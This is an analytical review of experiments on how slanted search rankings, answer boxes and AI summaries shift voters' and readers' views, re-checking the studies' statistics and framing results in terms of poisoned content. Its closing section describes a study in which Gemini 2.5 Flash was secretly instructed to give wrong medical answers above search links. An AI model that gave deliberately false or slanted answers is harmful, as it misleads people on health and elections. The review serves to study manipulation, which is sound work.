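Epstein thinks the order of search results has so much influence because people learn to trust the first one. Most searches look for a simple fact, such as the name of the governor of Texas, and the right answer nearly always appears at the top. This rewards people every day for trusting the top result, and they carry the habit over to questions that have no single right answer. Epstein compares the process to the conditioning of rats in a laboratory box.

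Epstein's laboratory tested the idea with 551 American voters. Each person first did five factual searches, such as finding the capital of Lesotho, with two minutes for each. For one group, the answer was always behind the first link. For the other, it could be behind any of the 12 links except the top two. Both groups then researched Cameron and Miliband using search rankings that either favored one candidate or, as a control, were mixed. Vote manipulation power was 34.6% in the group that had learned to trust the first link and 17.1% in the other.

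This comparison covers only the people who got all five factual questions right. Buried answers were harder to find, so 255 of 312 people qualified in the first group but only 100 of 239 in the second. Those 100 were probably more patient or thorough than average, and such people may resist a slanted ranking whatever training they get. Because the comparison excludes more than half of the second group, random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

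Even if the difference is real, it could have arisen because the training changed what people read. The group with buried answers later spent an average of 51 seconds on web pages linked from beyond the first page of results, compared with 20 seconds for the others. Material favouring the other candidate was further down the list, so this extra reading would explain the smaller shift even if nobody's trust in top-ranked pages had changed.

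### Believing the top result, or only reading it

In all the election experiments, it is unclear whether a high rank made pages seem more authoritative or only determined which pages people read. In the American online study, people searched for about five minutes on average and concentrated on the first page of results, where five of the six links favoured the same candidate. The order of the links determined most of what they saw, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

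In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of search results changes people's attitudes. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied how strongly the ranking leaned to one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the degree of slant. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards whichever view was in the majority among the results they had examined. The researchers concluded that order may not be what drives the Search Engine Manipulation Effect, and that exposure to more results on one side may contribute to it. The evidence on exposure is weaker than the null result on order, because participants chose what to open, and someone already leaning one way may open more pages on that side.

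In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023) measured trust directly in three online experiments with 3,196 people. They showed participants mock Google pages for questions about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. Participants had to scroll to the bottom, past all ten results. They picked one to click and then rated how trustworthy particular results seemed. Higher-ranked results drew more clicks, but people did not trust them more. In some conditions, the researchers placed a false result among the top three. Participants distrusted it despite its position, and it did not lower their trust in the accurate results below.

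Williams-Ceci and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the Cornell study *In Google we trust*. Other researchers had cited it as evidence that people find high-ranked information more credible, but it showed only that students relied on Google to put relevant links first. An economic study of click rates by Glick et al. reached a compatible result, finding that rank raises clicks partly because attention is scarce, but mainly because the search engine's reputation stands in for the website's own. People can trust Google to tell them what is worth opening and still make up their own minds about what they read.

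The evidence therefore favours exposure as the explanation, with some reservations. People are more careful when rating a highlighted result for trustworthiness than in an ordinary search, and many Americans already had firm views on Covid vaccines by the time of these experiments. Neither Draws and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues used the election design, so their studies do not show directly that exposure produced the 37% and 39% results.

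The election experiments found a large shift in votes. All participants could reach the same pages, so this report treats the shift as a placement effect, even though it probably happened because position determined what people read.

The two research groups also got opposite results with warnings. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a banner warning that the results' sources might be unreliable, and it lowered trust in the accurate results but not in the false one. This general warning gave participants reason to doubt every result, including the accurate ones. In the election experiments, the banner stated the direction of the slant and the labels identified individual results, so participants knew what to discount.

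### Strangers, slanted pages and a few minutes

The effects were largest when participants knew little about the candidates. The San Diego groups averaged 1.4 on a ten-point scale of familiarity with the Australian candidates. In the American online study, vote manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew more. The Indian voters rated their familiarity at about 8, and the slanted ranking moved the vote share by less than 4 points. The Indian study also differed in having three candidates and taking place during a campaign, so familiarity may not fully explain the smaller effect.

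This makes the headline figures a poor guide to real elections, but they may be a better guide to the effects of poisoned content, because readers have no earlier opinion of a person, product or restaurant that an attacker has invented.

Experiments on subjects other than elections found similar but smaller effects. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject. The number of people holding the view that the search results favoured grew by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. For artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or 12.6 percentage points. The first two experiments date from March 2016, well before most people had used a chatbot.

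The slant was also far stronger than most real manipulation would be. For the British election, the researchers picked the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each candidate and put one side's pages on top. Someone who plants a comment or builds a fake website may get a single place in the list, among ordinary pages. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound. Participants also could not change the search terms, whereas real searchers who dislike the first page often try again.

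Every participant answered the second voting question immediately after searching. The 2015 paper says the shift might last only hours, but speculates that repeated exposure during a campaign would make it stronger and more stable. These experiments did not test that. How long the shift lasts matters much more for an election weeks away than for someone about to send money or book a table.

In his Senate testimony, Epstein goes much further and states that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes in the 2016 presidential election. The experiments cannot establish that, because they estimate how a slanted ranking could affect undecided people and did not test whether Google's ranking was slanted.

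None of these participants saw a finished answer either. They had to open links, read whole pages and form a view from several of them, which gave them some chance of reading the opposing side's arguments. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the same laboratory later removed much of that work by putting a slanted answer box above the links.

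## Wrong and slanted answer boxes above search links

Google began putting answer boxes on its results pages in 2014, and some of the answers were badly wrong. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper by Epstein and three colleagues, gives examples. In June 2015, a search for who would be the next president brought up a box reading "Hillary Clinton is the next President of the United States". In 2017, a search for presidents in the Ku Klux Klan brought up a box naming four, though according to the paper none had ever been a member.

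Epstein's laboratory in California and a group at the University of Regensburg in Germany tested how far people follow answer boxes above search links. Their experiments came before AI answers, and later studies build on them. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the Regensburg results as the reason for placing a wrong AI answer above search links.

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) sent Google 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy. An answer box appeared on 33% of the results pages and an AI Overview on 84%. On the 22% of pages that had both, the two were inconsistent with each other a third of the time.

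### A slanted box above slanted links

Epstein and colleagues recruited 421 American voters for their first box experiment and reused the method of their earlier election studies, again with Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott as the candidates. Everyone saw links ordered to favour one candidate. About half also saw a box above the links, and the box favoured the same candidate. Because both groups saw slanted links, any difference between them comes from the box.

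The boxes were blunt. One opened with "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and then disparaged Abbott in words taken from a web page. Real boxes can be nearly as blunt. In 2017, when one of the researchers searched for a comparison of two music services, Google showed a box that quoted *Business Insider* recommending Google's own service.

The box made little difference to votes. Vote manipulation power, the percentage growth in the favoured candidate's supporters, was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). If each group started out evenly split, the favoured candidate gained about 22 percentage points of vote share without the box and 24 with it. When participants placed themselves on an 11-point scale between the two candidates, those who saw the box moved slightly less than the others (1.89 points against 1.96).

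With only about 210 people in each group, the margin of error on the 2-point difference in vote share is roughly 9 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers suspected a ceiling effect, in which the slanted links had already moved nearly everyone who was open to persuasion and the box had nothing to add.

People who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 links, compared with 4.25 for the others, a drop of 21% that is unlikely to be chance. They spent almost as long searching (240 seconds against 254, not a significant difference). The evidence supports the fall in clicks, but not the claim in the paper's abstract that a box can reduce search times. In the next experiment, people searched slightly longer with a box, but again the difference was not significant.

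### A slanted box above balanced links

To remove the ceiling, the researchers ran a second experiment with 177 people in which links favouring Abbott alternated with links favouring Gillard. Among the 58 people who saw no box, Gillard's share rose from 41% to 52%, which is not a statistically significant shift in so small a group. Among the other 119, who saw a box favouring one candidate, vote manipulation power was 38.6%.

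*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* converts its overall vote manipulation power of 38.6% into 19.5 votes shifted out of every 100 undecided voters, assuming they start evenly split, which the real participants seem not to have been. It also reports separate figures for the 23 people who noticed the slant (12.5%) and the 96 who did not (44.4%). The only whole numbers that fit all three percentages give the favoured candidate 44 supporters before the search and 61 after it, a rise of 14 points, from 37% to 51%. Vote manipulation power looks large partly because the candidate started with only 44 supporters. If the same 17 people had joined a candidate who began with half the group, the figure would have been about 29%.

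The significance test for this result is also unsound. Treating 38.6% as a share of the 119 participants and comparing it with 0% of the 58 who saw no box gives exactly the published value (z = −5.50). But 38.6% is the growth in a candidate's support, which corresponds to 17 people, or 14% of the participants.

The 11-point scale gives better evidence that the box had an effect. On it, preferences moved 0.89 points towards the favoured candidate (d = 0.26, p < 0.001), less than half the 1.96 points that slanted links alone produced in the first experiment. The box was therefore probably weaker than the slanted links, even though their vote manipulation power was similar (38.6% for the box and 44.1% for the links).

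People's votes moved more than their opinions. After searching, participants rated both candidates lower for overall impression, trustworthiness and likeability. The opponent's ratings fell by about half a point more than the favoured candidate's, a gap the researchers did not count as significant. In the first experiment, by contrast, slanted links had cut the opponent's ratings by more than two points on the same ten-point scale. The box contained a verdict and hardly any information, so some people apparently adopted the verdict without forming much of a view of the candidates. A one-line recommendation may likewise be enough for someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city.

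In this experiment, people who noticed the slant shifted less towards the favoured candidate than those who did not, the reverse of the usual pattern with slanted links. The researchers' explanation is that the trust people learn from everyday factual searches extends to ranked lists but not to a lone box. The evidence for the reversal is very thin. Among the 23 people who noticed, the favoured candidate's supporters rose from eight to nine. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share who noticed, 12.5% in one place and 19.3% in another.

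### One spoken answer and no links

The third experiment removed the search links. Its 1,138 participants used a simulated voice assistant called Dyslexa to learn about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates in Australia's 2019 election. They chose one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard an answer to each. The two slanted versions gave nearly identical answers with the candidates' names swapped. When asked which candidate wanted closer relations with the United States, Dyslexa named the favoured one and added that the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. In some groups, the second answer favoured the opponent, to disguise the slant.

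| Questions asked | Answers | Vote manipulation power | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slanted | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| 4 | all slanted | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| 4 | second one favours the opponent | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| 6 | all slanted | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| 6 | second one favours the opponent | 50.0% | 7.1% |

A single spoken answer moved preferences by 1.09 points on the 11-point scale, compared with 0.89 for a slanted box above balanced links. The experiments used different elections and participants, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little evidence that balanced links protected people from a slanted box. Repetition had a larger effect. Six answers with the same slant moved preferences by about 2.5 points, though by then two in five people had noticed the slant.

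Epstein and colleagues calculate that slanted single answers could shift 2.9 million votes in an American election with 150 million voters, a tenth of them undecided. The estimate assumes that every such system favours the same candidate and that a shift measured minutes after a search would last until polling day. The three experiments tested neither assumption.

### Four medical questions

*Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) used questions with known answers, so an answer box could be plainly wrong. A slanted box about an election can't be, because participants can disagree about which candidate is better. The study asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction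 (stretching the spine) helps with low back pain. In a pilot with 28 people, most had been unsure about all four. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment and were the study's source for the correct answers, sealants and melatonin work, while antioxidants and traction do not.

Each participant answered all four questions yes or no, before and after seeing a results page, and saw a different version of the page for each question. One version had ten ordinary links. The other three had a box above nine links, and the box gave the correct answer, the wrong answer, or the opposite of the participant's first answer.

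Every page contained five correct and five incorrect results, counting the box, so under a wrong box five of the nine links were correct. Participants could not open the links and took about 95 seconds per page, or less than ten seconds per result. Unlike in the election experiments, they had to rate the credibility of every result before moving on, so they are unlikely to have answered wrongly simply because they missed the correct links.

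The share of correct answers fell from 62.5% to 32.3% after a wrong answer box and rose from 60.4% to 75.0% after a correct one. It fell from 69.8% to 65.6% with links only, and from 60.4% to 54.2% with a contradicting box.

### Each person counted ten times

Bink and colleagues report that all four of these changes are statistically significant, but their figures cannot be right. They used McNemar's test, which suits yes-or-no answers that the same people give twice. It ignores everyone whose answer stayed the same and compares the number who switched in one direction, b, with the number who switched in the other, c:

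(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the page had no influence, about as many people would switch each way and the value would be small. By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. The value can't exceed the number of people who switched, because the difference between b and c, the numbers switching each way, can't be larger than their sum. With 96 participants, the maximum is therefore 96, but the paper reports 225.73 for the wrong box.

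The likely cause is that the data held one row for each credibility rating. Each person rated ten results per page, which makes 3,840 rows, the same number implied by the paper's analysis of search times. If each person's answer appeared in ten rows, the test treated 96 people as 960. Recalculating on that assumption, with the usual correction for small samples, reproduces all four published values to two decimal places.

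The main result, that 29 fewer people gave the correct answer after a wrong box, is significant even in the least favourable case. If all 96 people switched, the test value would be 29²/96, or about 8.8, well above the threshold of 3.84 (p = 0.003). After a correct box, 14 more people gave the correct answer, but the same worst case gives 14²/96, or about 2.0, which is not significant. Whether this gain is significant depends on how many people switched, which the paper does not report.

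Working backwards from the published values fills the gap:

| Version of the page | Right before | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 67 | 14 | 10 | 63 |
| Correct box | 58 | 10 | 24 | 72 |
| Wrong box | 60 | 33 | 4 | 31 |
| Box contradicting the first opinion | 58 | 29 | 23 | 52 |

With these counts, the test statistic for the wrong box is 22.7, far beyond chance. For the correct box it is 5.8 (p = 0.016), which passes the usual threshold but not the stricter one needed for four tests on the same data. It is 0.7 for both the links-only page and the page with a contradicting box, so the reported declines on those pages are no larger than chance would produce.

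### The same pull in both directions

A wrong box lowered accuracy by 30 points, while a correct box raised it by only 15, mainly because more people started with a correct answer than with a wrong one. Of the 60 people who were right before seeing a wrong box, 33 (55%) switched to its answer. Of the 38 who were wrong before seeing a correct box, 24 (63%) switched to its answer, so a false answer does not appear to have been twice as persuasive as a true one.

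The contradicting box gives the clearest measure of influence because it always opposed what the person thought. With this box, 52 of the 96 people changed their minds, compared with 24 when there were only links, an increase of about 29 percentage points. This effect doesn't show in the paper's accuracy figures for this page because some boxes led people to the right answer and others to the wrong one.

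If these figures held generally, a search engine whose boxes were correct more than about 58% of the time would leave its users better informed than one with no boxes. Bink and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that a search engine should show a box only when it can be confident that the answer is correct. Their rule is safer against an attacker, who will pick queries for which the box is wrong.

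### Credible, confident and wrong

Participants gave the boxes an average credibility rating of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.49 for an ordinary link in the top position. Wrong boxes got higher ratings (8.53) than correct ones (6.83). The experiment used only eight box texts, one correct and one wrong for each question, so clearer wording or a better-known source in a few of the wrong texts would be enough to produce this difference, even if people don't generally find falsehoods more credible.

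The box did not noticeably affect how people rated the other results. Their ratings matched the truth about 33% of the time on every version of the page. Anchoring might have lowered that figure after a wrong box, by leading people to judge the links below by whether they agreed with it. Excluding "unsure" ratings, the match was 48%, no better than chance. This helps to explain why five correct links did so little to counter a wrong box, since people saw them but could not tell them from the incorrect ones.

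It is harder to say why the box had an advantage. Bink and colleagues credit its prominent position and its separation from the other results, but its text also differed. Four judges had picked the box texts for how usefully they answered the question, while the ordinary extracts were automatic summaries of whole pages, some of which may not have answered it. People looking for a yes or no may have relied on the box because it was the clearest statement on the results page.

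Participants became more certain of their answers whatever they saw. On a seven-point scale, certainty rose by 0.80 points with links only, 1.35 with a correct box and 1.53 with a wrong one. The tests behind these figures have the same tenfold error. The smallest published test statistic is 177,910, but the maximum possible with 96 people is 4,656. The rise after a wrong box was still large compared with the spread of the answers (d = 0.77), and would probably be statistically significant in a correct test with 96 people. People who had just adopted a false answer were at least as certain as people who had adopted a true one.

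After a wrong box, 80.4% of people who had been unsure at the start (41 of 51) gave a wrong final answer, compared with 43.8% of those who had been confident. With links only, the two groups did about equally well (34.0% and 38.7% wrong). Many of the unsure people had been wrong to begin with, so the 80.4% overstates how many the box misled. Only 25 of the 51 changed their answer, which is still about twice the rate among confident people (8 of 32).

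### School uniforms, obesity and patents

A year later, a partly different team ran a follow-up on topics where neither side is simply wrong. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) used the questions of whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist and whether students should have to wear uniforms. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. They recruited 256 people and kept the 182 who had a neutral or mild opinion on at least one topic. Each participant saw an answer box that argued for or against a claim. Below it were nine credible links that alternated between the two sides, and participants could open any of them.

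The boxes influenced people again. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a favourable box moved 0.55 points towards the claim, and people who saw an opposing box moved 0.28 points away from it (d = 0.70). Only 18% of participants opened any result, and just over half of all clicks went to the box.

Some people adopted the box's reasoning as well as its conclusion. The researchers sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and functional. Among the 99 people who had not already used the box's type of argument, 32 used it after searching. The researchers compared this with the one in seven expected by chance, which is a weak benchmark because it assumes that people think of all seven types equally often and doesn't account for the arguments in the links below the box. A better benchmark would have been how often people used a type of argument after seeing a box that did not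 contain it.

The participants were not careless. Many explained what had persuaded them, and one wrote that the box "did not seem like it came from a reputable source". Those who searched for longer changed their opinions about as much as those who searched briefly. Large reversals were uncommon, though. Of the people with a mild opinion that the box contradicted, 14% switched to its side, while in the medical study 54% changed their answer after a contradicting box. The two measures differ, but it makes sense that someone guessing about melatonin is more easily swayed than someone with an opinion about school uniforms.

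The follow-up comes closer to measuring a placement effect. For each topic, the same four web pages always took the top four positions, and the researchers varied which one appeared first, in the box. The 0.83-point gap between the two groups therefore reflects which page the researchers promoted, since the others remained visible as ordinary links. The study cannot give a presence effect because every group saw a box.

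Promotion moved the chosen page to the top and also added a border and a passage with the answer in bold. Tim Draws, one of the researchers, had earlier found with other colleagues that reordering ordinary links on debated topics made little difference to attitudes. The box's format may therefore matter more than its rank, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question. To measure the effect of placement alone, researchers would have to show the same box in two positions, and neither the Californian nor the Regensburg group did that.

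## Moving an AI summary from the top to the middle of the page

Xu, Dash and colleagues ran that comparison with an AI answer instead of an answer box. They placed the AI answer either above the links or among them, and a control group saw only the links.

### A results page about raw milk

The team recruited 2,004 American adults in April 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the country on age, sex and political affiliation but was well educated, with 63% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Each person looked at one results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified (GMO) foods and then answered a short survey. Half finished within about four and a half minutes.

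On the raw-milk page, the query was "what should i know about raw milk?" One version had a box labeled "AI Overview", with about 100 words under four subheadings. It listed only benefits: raw milk helps people who cannot digest lactose, protects children against asthma and allergies, strengthens the immune system and keeps its full nutritional value. The harms version listed kidney failure, paralysis, the bird flu virus and bacteria such as E. coli and Salmonella.

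The page also had twelve search results in random order, the same ones for everyone who got that topic. Four reported benefits of raw milk, four reported harms, and four were neutral, such as one on state laws about its sale. The researchers wrote them from material published by credible sources, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each result had a headline, a short extract and an invented web address such as factcenter.com, so that nobody would judge a claim by its source's reputation.

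GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the AI answers from those same twelve results, with instructions to stress one side. Everything in the box was also in the links, which the control group could read, so any effect of the box must come from selecting and repeating one side's claims. Poisoned content, by contrast, often introduces a claim that the reader would not otherwise see.

After seeing the page, participants rated the practice in question, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The attitude score is the average of the three ratings. Participants also rated how likely they were to do it themselves and how much they supported a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

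### Attitudes in the five groups

The researchers combined the two positions to estimate the presence effect. An answer that stressed benefits raised the attitude score by 0.375 points compared with no AI answer, and an answer that stressed harms lowered it by 0.398. Both are close to a standardised difference (d) of 0.25 and very unlikely to be chance. The average scores of the separate groups show what position added:

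| Version of the page | Average attitude (1 to 6) | Difference from no AI answer | Estimated share with a favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, at the top | 3.89 | +0.46 | 60% |
| Benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | +0.31 | 56% |
| No AI answer | 3.43 | – | 48% |
| Harms, in the middle | 3.17 | −0.26 | 42% |
| Harms, at the top | 2.92 | −0.51 | 35% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores follow a bell curve and counts everyone above 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, as favourable.

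The AI answer shifted attitudes towards its slant in both positions, and the shift was larger when the answer was at the top. Moving the benefits answer from the middle to the top raised the attitude score by 0.145 points (d = 0.10), which is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.16). Making the same move with the harms answer lowered the score by 0.255 points (d = 0.17), which is significant (p = 0.033).

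The measured effect of position was somewhat larger for harms, but the 0.11-point difference between the two placement effects could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.46). It is more sensible to read the results as one modest effect of position than as an effect limited to warnings.

The benefits and harms groups were 0.63 standardised units apart when the AI answer was at the top of the page and 0.37 apart when it was in the middle. The effect at the top is similar in size to the one the Regensburg group found for answer boxes on school uniforms, obesity and patents (d = 0.70). The comparison is loose, because the Regensburg researchers measured how much each person's opinion changed and left out people with strong views.

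### How much the top position magnifies an answer

The published presence effects average the two positions, and the groups were almost the same size, so the effect at each position follows from simple arithmetic. The top position must lie half of the placement effect above the average, and the middle position half of it below:

Benefits, top: 0.375 + 0.145/2 ≈ 0.45
Benefits, middle: 0.375 − 0.145/2 ≈ 0.30
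Harms, top: 0.398 + 0.255/2 ≈ 0.53
Harms, middle: 0.398 − 0.255/2 ≈ 0.27

An answer at the top therefore moved attitudes about 1.5 times as far as the same answer in the middle when it stressed benefits, and about 1.9 times as far when it stressed harms. The ratios from the group averages in the table (1.5 and 2.0) differ slightly because the published effects adjust for topic, familiarity with the issue and trust in AI.

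These ratios are imprecise. Each one divides by the effect in the middle of the page, which is small and uncertain, so a small chance variation in the middle group changes the ratio a lot. Allowing for chance, the ratio for benefits could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.9, which includes 1, or no difference between positions. The ratio for harms could be anywhere from 1.1 to about 10.

Combining the two slants gives a steadier figure. Call the average attitude B after a benefits answer, H after a harms answer and C with no AI answer. The average pull towards the slant is

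((B − C) + (C − H)) / 2 = (B − H) / 2

The control group cancels out, which removes one source of error. The pull was (3.89 − 2.92)/2, or about 0.49 points, with the summary at the top, and (3.74 − 3.17)/2, or about 0.29 points, with it in the middle. The ratio is 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.1 to 2.8.

An AI answer in the middle of the page kept about 59% of the influence it had at the top, with an interval of roughly 35% to 88%. Moving the answer down probably weakened its influence, but the reduction could be slight or more than half. Even at the low end of the interval, about a third of the influence remains, which limits how much moving manipulated answers down the page could reduce harm.

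### Intentions and policies

Xu and colleagues found no significant placement effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. They suggest that people may pay less attention to an answer's position when a judgement has larger consequences. Applying the same formula to these two outcomes shows that the evidence for that explanation is weak:

| Outcome | Pull towards the slant, middle | Pull towards the slant, top | Difference (95% interval) |
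|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32) |
| Policy support | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.18) |

Placing the summary at the top rather than the middle of the page nearly doubled its effect on intentions, about the same proportional increase as for attitudes. The difference was not statistically significant because the effect on intentions was smaller to begin with and the answers varied more, partly because the researchers measured intentions with one question instead of three. The data are about as consistent with placement affecting intentions as with it having no effect. For policy support, the estimated effect of placement is close to zero, although the data are still consistent with an effect of 0.1 points.

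The effect of showing an AI answer at all also depended on its slant. Answers that emphasized harms made people less willing to do things like drink raw milk or eat sweeteners (by 0.35 points) and changed their policy views by about the same amount. Answers that emphasized benefits had no significant effect on either outcome. The abstract's statement that AI answers influenced all three outcomes is true of the two slants combined, but most of the influence on intentions and policy views came from warnings. At least on topics like these, an attacker may therefore find it easier to frighten people away from a rival's product than to sell one.

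The researchers probably reversed the scale on the policy question, so that a low score means strong support for restrictions. They describe the question as measuring support for restrictions, yet the average score fell after people read an answer about harms. Without a reversed scale, this would mean that reading about the dangers made people want fewer restrictions, which contradicts the stated finding. The average of about 2 out of 6 would also mean that most Americans oppose such rules.

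### Why position might have mattered

Xu and colleagues had predicted that anchoring would explain the placement effect. Consistent with this, *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people in a later experiment with product reviews tended to anchor on the first source they saw. But visibility or perceived authority could also have produced the effect.

The visibility explanation can be roughly checked against participants' reports of whether they noticed and read the AI answer on their page. At the top, 627 of 808 (78%) said they had done both, compared with 587 of 800 (73%) in the middle. If the answer influenced only its readers, and influenced each of them equally in either position, the extra readers would have raised the pull from 0.29 points in the middle to about 0.30 at the top. The actual figure at the top was 0.49, so the difference in readership accounts for less than a tenth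 of the gap. This check relies on people's memory of what they read, and it cannot detect whether those who read the answer at the top read it more carefully.

Among participants who had read the answer, trust in its accuracy did not depend on its position (p = 0.94). Position also made no difference to how useful they found the answer or whether they would switch the feature off if they could. If the top spot had made the answer seem more authoritative, trust should have been higher there. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect of position.

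Anchoring is therefore the most likely of the three explanations, but only by elimination, because the researchers did not test it directly. A direct test could involve having people rate each link, then checking whether those who had read a benefits answer first rated the links about harms more harshly. The Regensburg group collected such ratings in its work on medical answer boxes and found that the boxes barely changed them.

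### Who moved more

Benefits answers had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. Each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, which is large next to the average effect of 0.375, while each extra point of trust increased it by 0.25 points. Neither trait clearly changed how harms answers affected attitudes, but people who trusted AI more did shift further in their intentions and policy views after reading about harms.

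Xu and colleagues attribute the familiarity result to novelty, since an argument is more persuasive the first time a person hears it. This agrees with the election experiments, in which slanted rankings influenced people most when they knew little about the candidates.

However, participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand. The ratings may therefore partly reflect the page itself, since reading a persuasive list of benefits might have made participants feel better informed or realise how little they knew.

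The experiment gives some idea of who follows AI answers, but not of who would benefit from having them lower on the page. The researchers tested whether familiarity with AI or trust in it changed the placement effect for each slant and outcome. None of these twelve tests reached the usual threshold of p = 0.05, while six of the twelve matching tests for the presence effect did. The researchers describe a few of the placement results as marginally significant, including one with p = 0.12, but chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in eight.

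### The fifth who misreported what they saw

When the survey asked whether the page had contained an AI answer, 387 people (19%) got it wrong, either saying no when they had seen one or yes when they had seen only links. The researchers note that the "AI Overview" label was in small type and that people who know little about AI may take such a box for an ordinary part of the page. One participant later contacted the researchers to say that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had concentrated on other parts of the page.

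These people spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, only 10 seconds less than everyone else, so they were not simply careless. Xu and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, then repeated it without them and still found a significant effect of placement on attitudes (p = 0.033).

If some people read an AI answer without noticing that a machine wrote it, neither a label saying so on the search page nor a general campaign to make people sceptical of AI will make them more cautious as they read it.

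### Too few people for so small an effect

The researchers planned for about 400 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.20 80% of the time. The measured placement effects were 0.10 and 0.17. If the true effect is 0.10, comparing two groups of 400 would detect it only about 30% of the time. To reach 80%, the researchers would have needed nearly 1,600 people in each group for an effect of 0.10, or about 530 for an effect of 0.17.

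In studies of this size, statistically significant effects also tend to be overestimates, because a small true effect often reaches the threshold only when chance inflates the estimate. The 0.255-point effect for harms may therefore be too high. The combined estimate of 0.20 is less likely to be inflated, since it uses all four groups and its p-value is about 0.01.

The published analysis also differs from the registered plan, which was to compare top and middle placement directly for each slant. The team instead tested both slants together and adjusted for topic, familiarity and trust in AI. They disclose the change and argue that it fits their hypothesis better, which is reasonable. The joint test found a significant effect of placement on attitudes (p = 0.021), whereas only one of the two separate tests gives a clear result. Estimates from the unadjusted group averages are much the same,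 so the adjustments did not create the effect.

People who saw an AI answer spent an average of 99 seconds on the page, against 86 seconds in the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Xu and colleagues infer that people paid equal attention whether or not an AI answer was present, because reading time did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.15), but that test did not combine the groups that saw an AI answer. Extra reading may therefore explain part of the effect of showing an AI answer. This problem does not apply to the effect of placement, because people spent 99 seconds on the page whether the answer was at the top or in the middle.

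### A page that nobody could click

Participants looked at a static page because the researchers asked them to. They had no question of their own to answer and could not open any of the results. In daily life, fewer people would probably scroll down to an answer in the middle, so the real advantage of the top position could be larger than 1.7 times.

Other features of the page could have made the measured effect larger or smaller than it would be in a real search. A real searcher can open a link, and a CDC page on raw milk might undo the effect of a slanted answer. The invented addresses also removed the names people use to decide which results to believe, so a slanted answer did not compete with a familiar health authority. The twelve results were balanced, though, whereas a real attacker may have slanted the links as well. With only four topics and eight AI texts, a few unusually persuasive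 passages could also have affected the findings.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and write that they used clickable results in a later study, then under review. Dash's *Publications and Contributions* page at the University of Washington Information School includes entries from 2026 but no title that matches that study. It does list a 2025 workshop paper by the same team on AI search tools and health information.

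The AI answers in this experiment were one-sided, but most were not outright false. Some did contain errors. The two raw-milk answers contradict each other on whether pasteurisation reduces the nutrients in milk, and the researchers debriefed participants whose pages contained false information. But there is no correct attitude score for sweeteners or GMO foods, so these scores do not show how many people an AI answer led to a false belief.

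## A deliberately wrong AI answer above live search results

In the raw-milk experiment, people looked at a fixed page, could not open anything on it, and gave opinions on issues without a single right answer. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink and colleagues instead gave participants a yes-or-no medical question and let them type their own searches and open real web pages. Two of the three groups also had an AI answer at the top of the page, written by a model that the researchers had instructed to get the question wrong.

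### One question, three kinds of page

The researchers recruited 261 people through Prolific and gave each one a question at random: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. All three questions also appeared in the 2022 answer-box study. Few participants knew much about their topic, and average familiarity on a seven-point scale ranged from 1.8 for antioxidants to 3.1 for traction. Everyone then searched for as long as they liked, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence.

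The first group (88 people) saw only links. The second (81 people) also saw an AI answer above the links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote this answer from extracts of the search results. The model had hidden instructions to give the wrong answer whenever a participant searched for an answer to the medical question. The third group (92 people) saw the same kind of wrong answer and had a chat assistant that coached them in checking sources.

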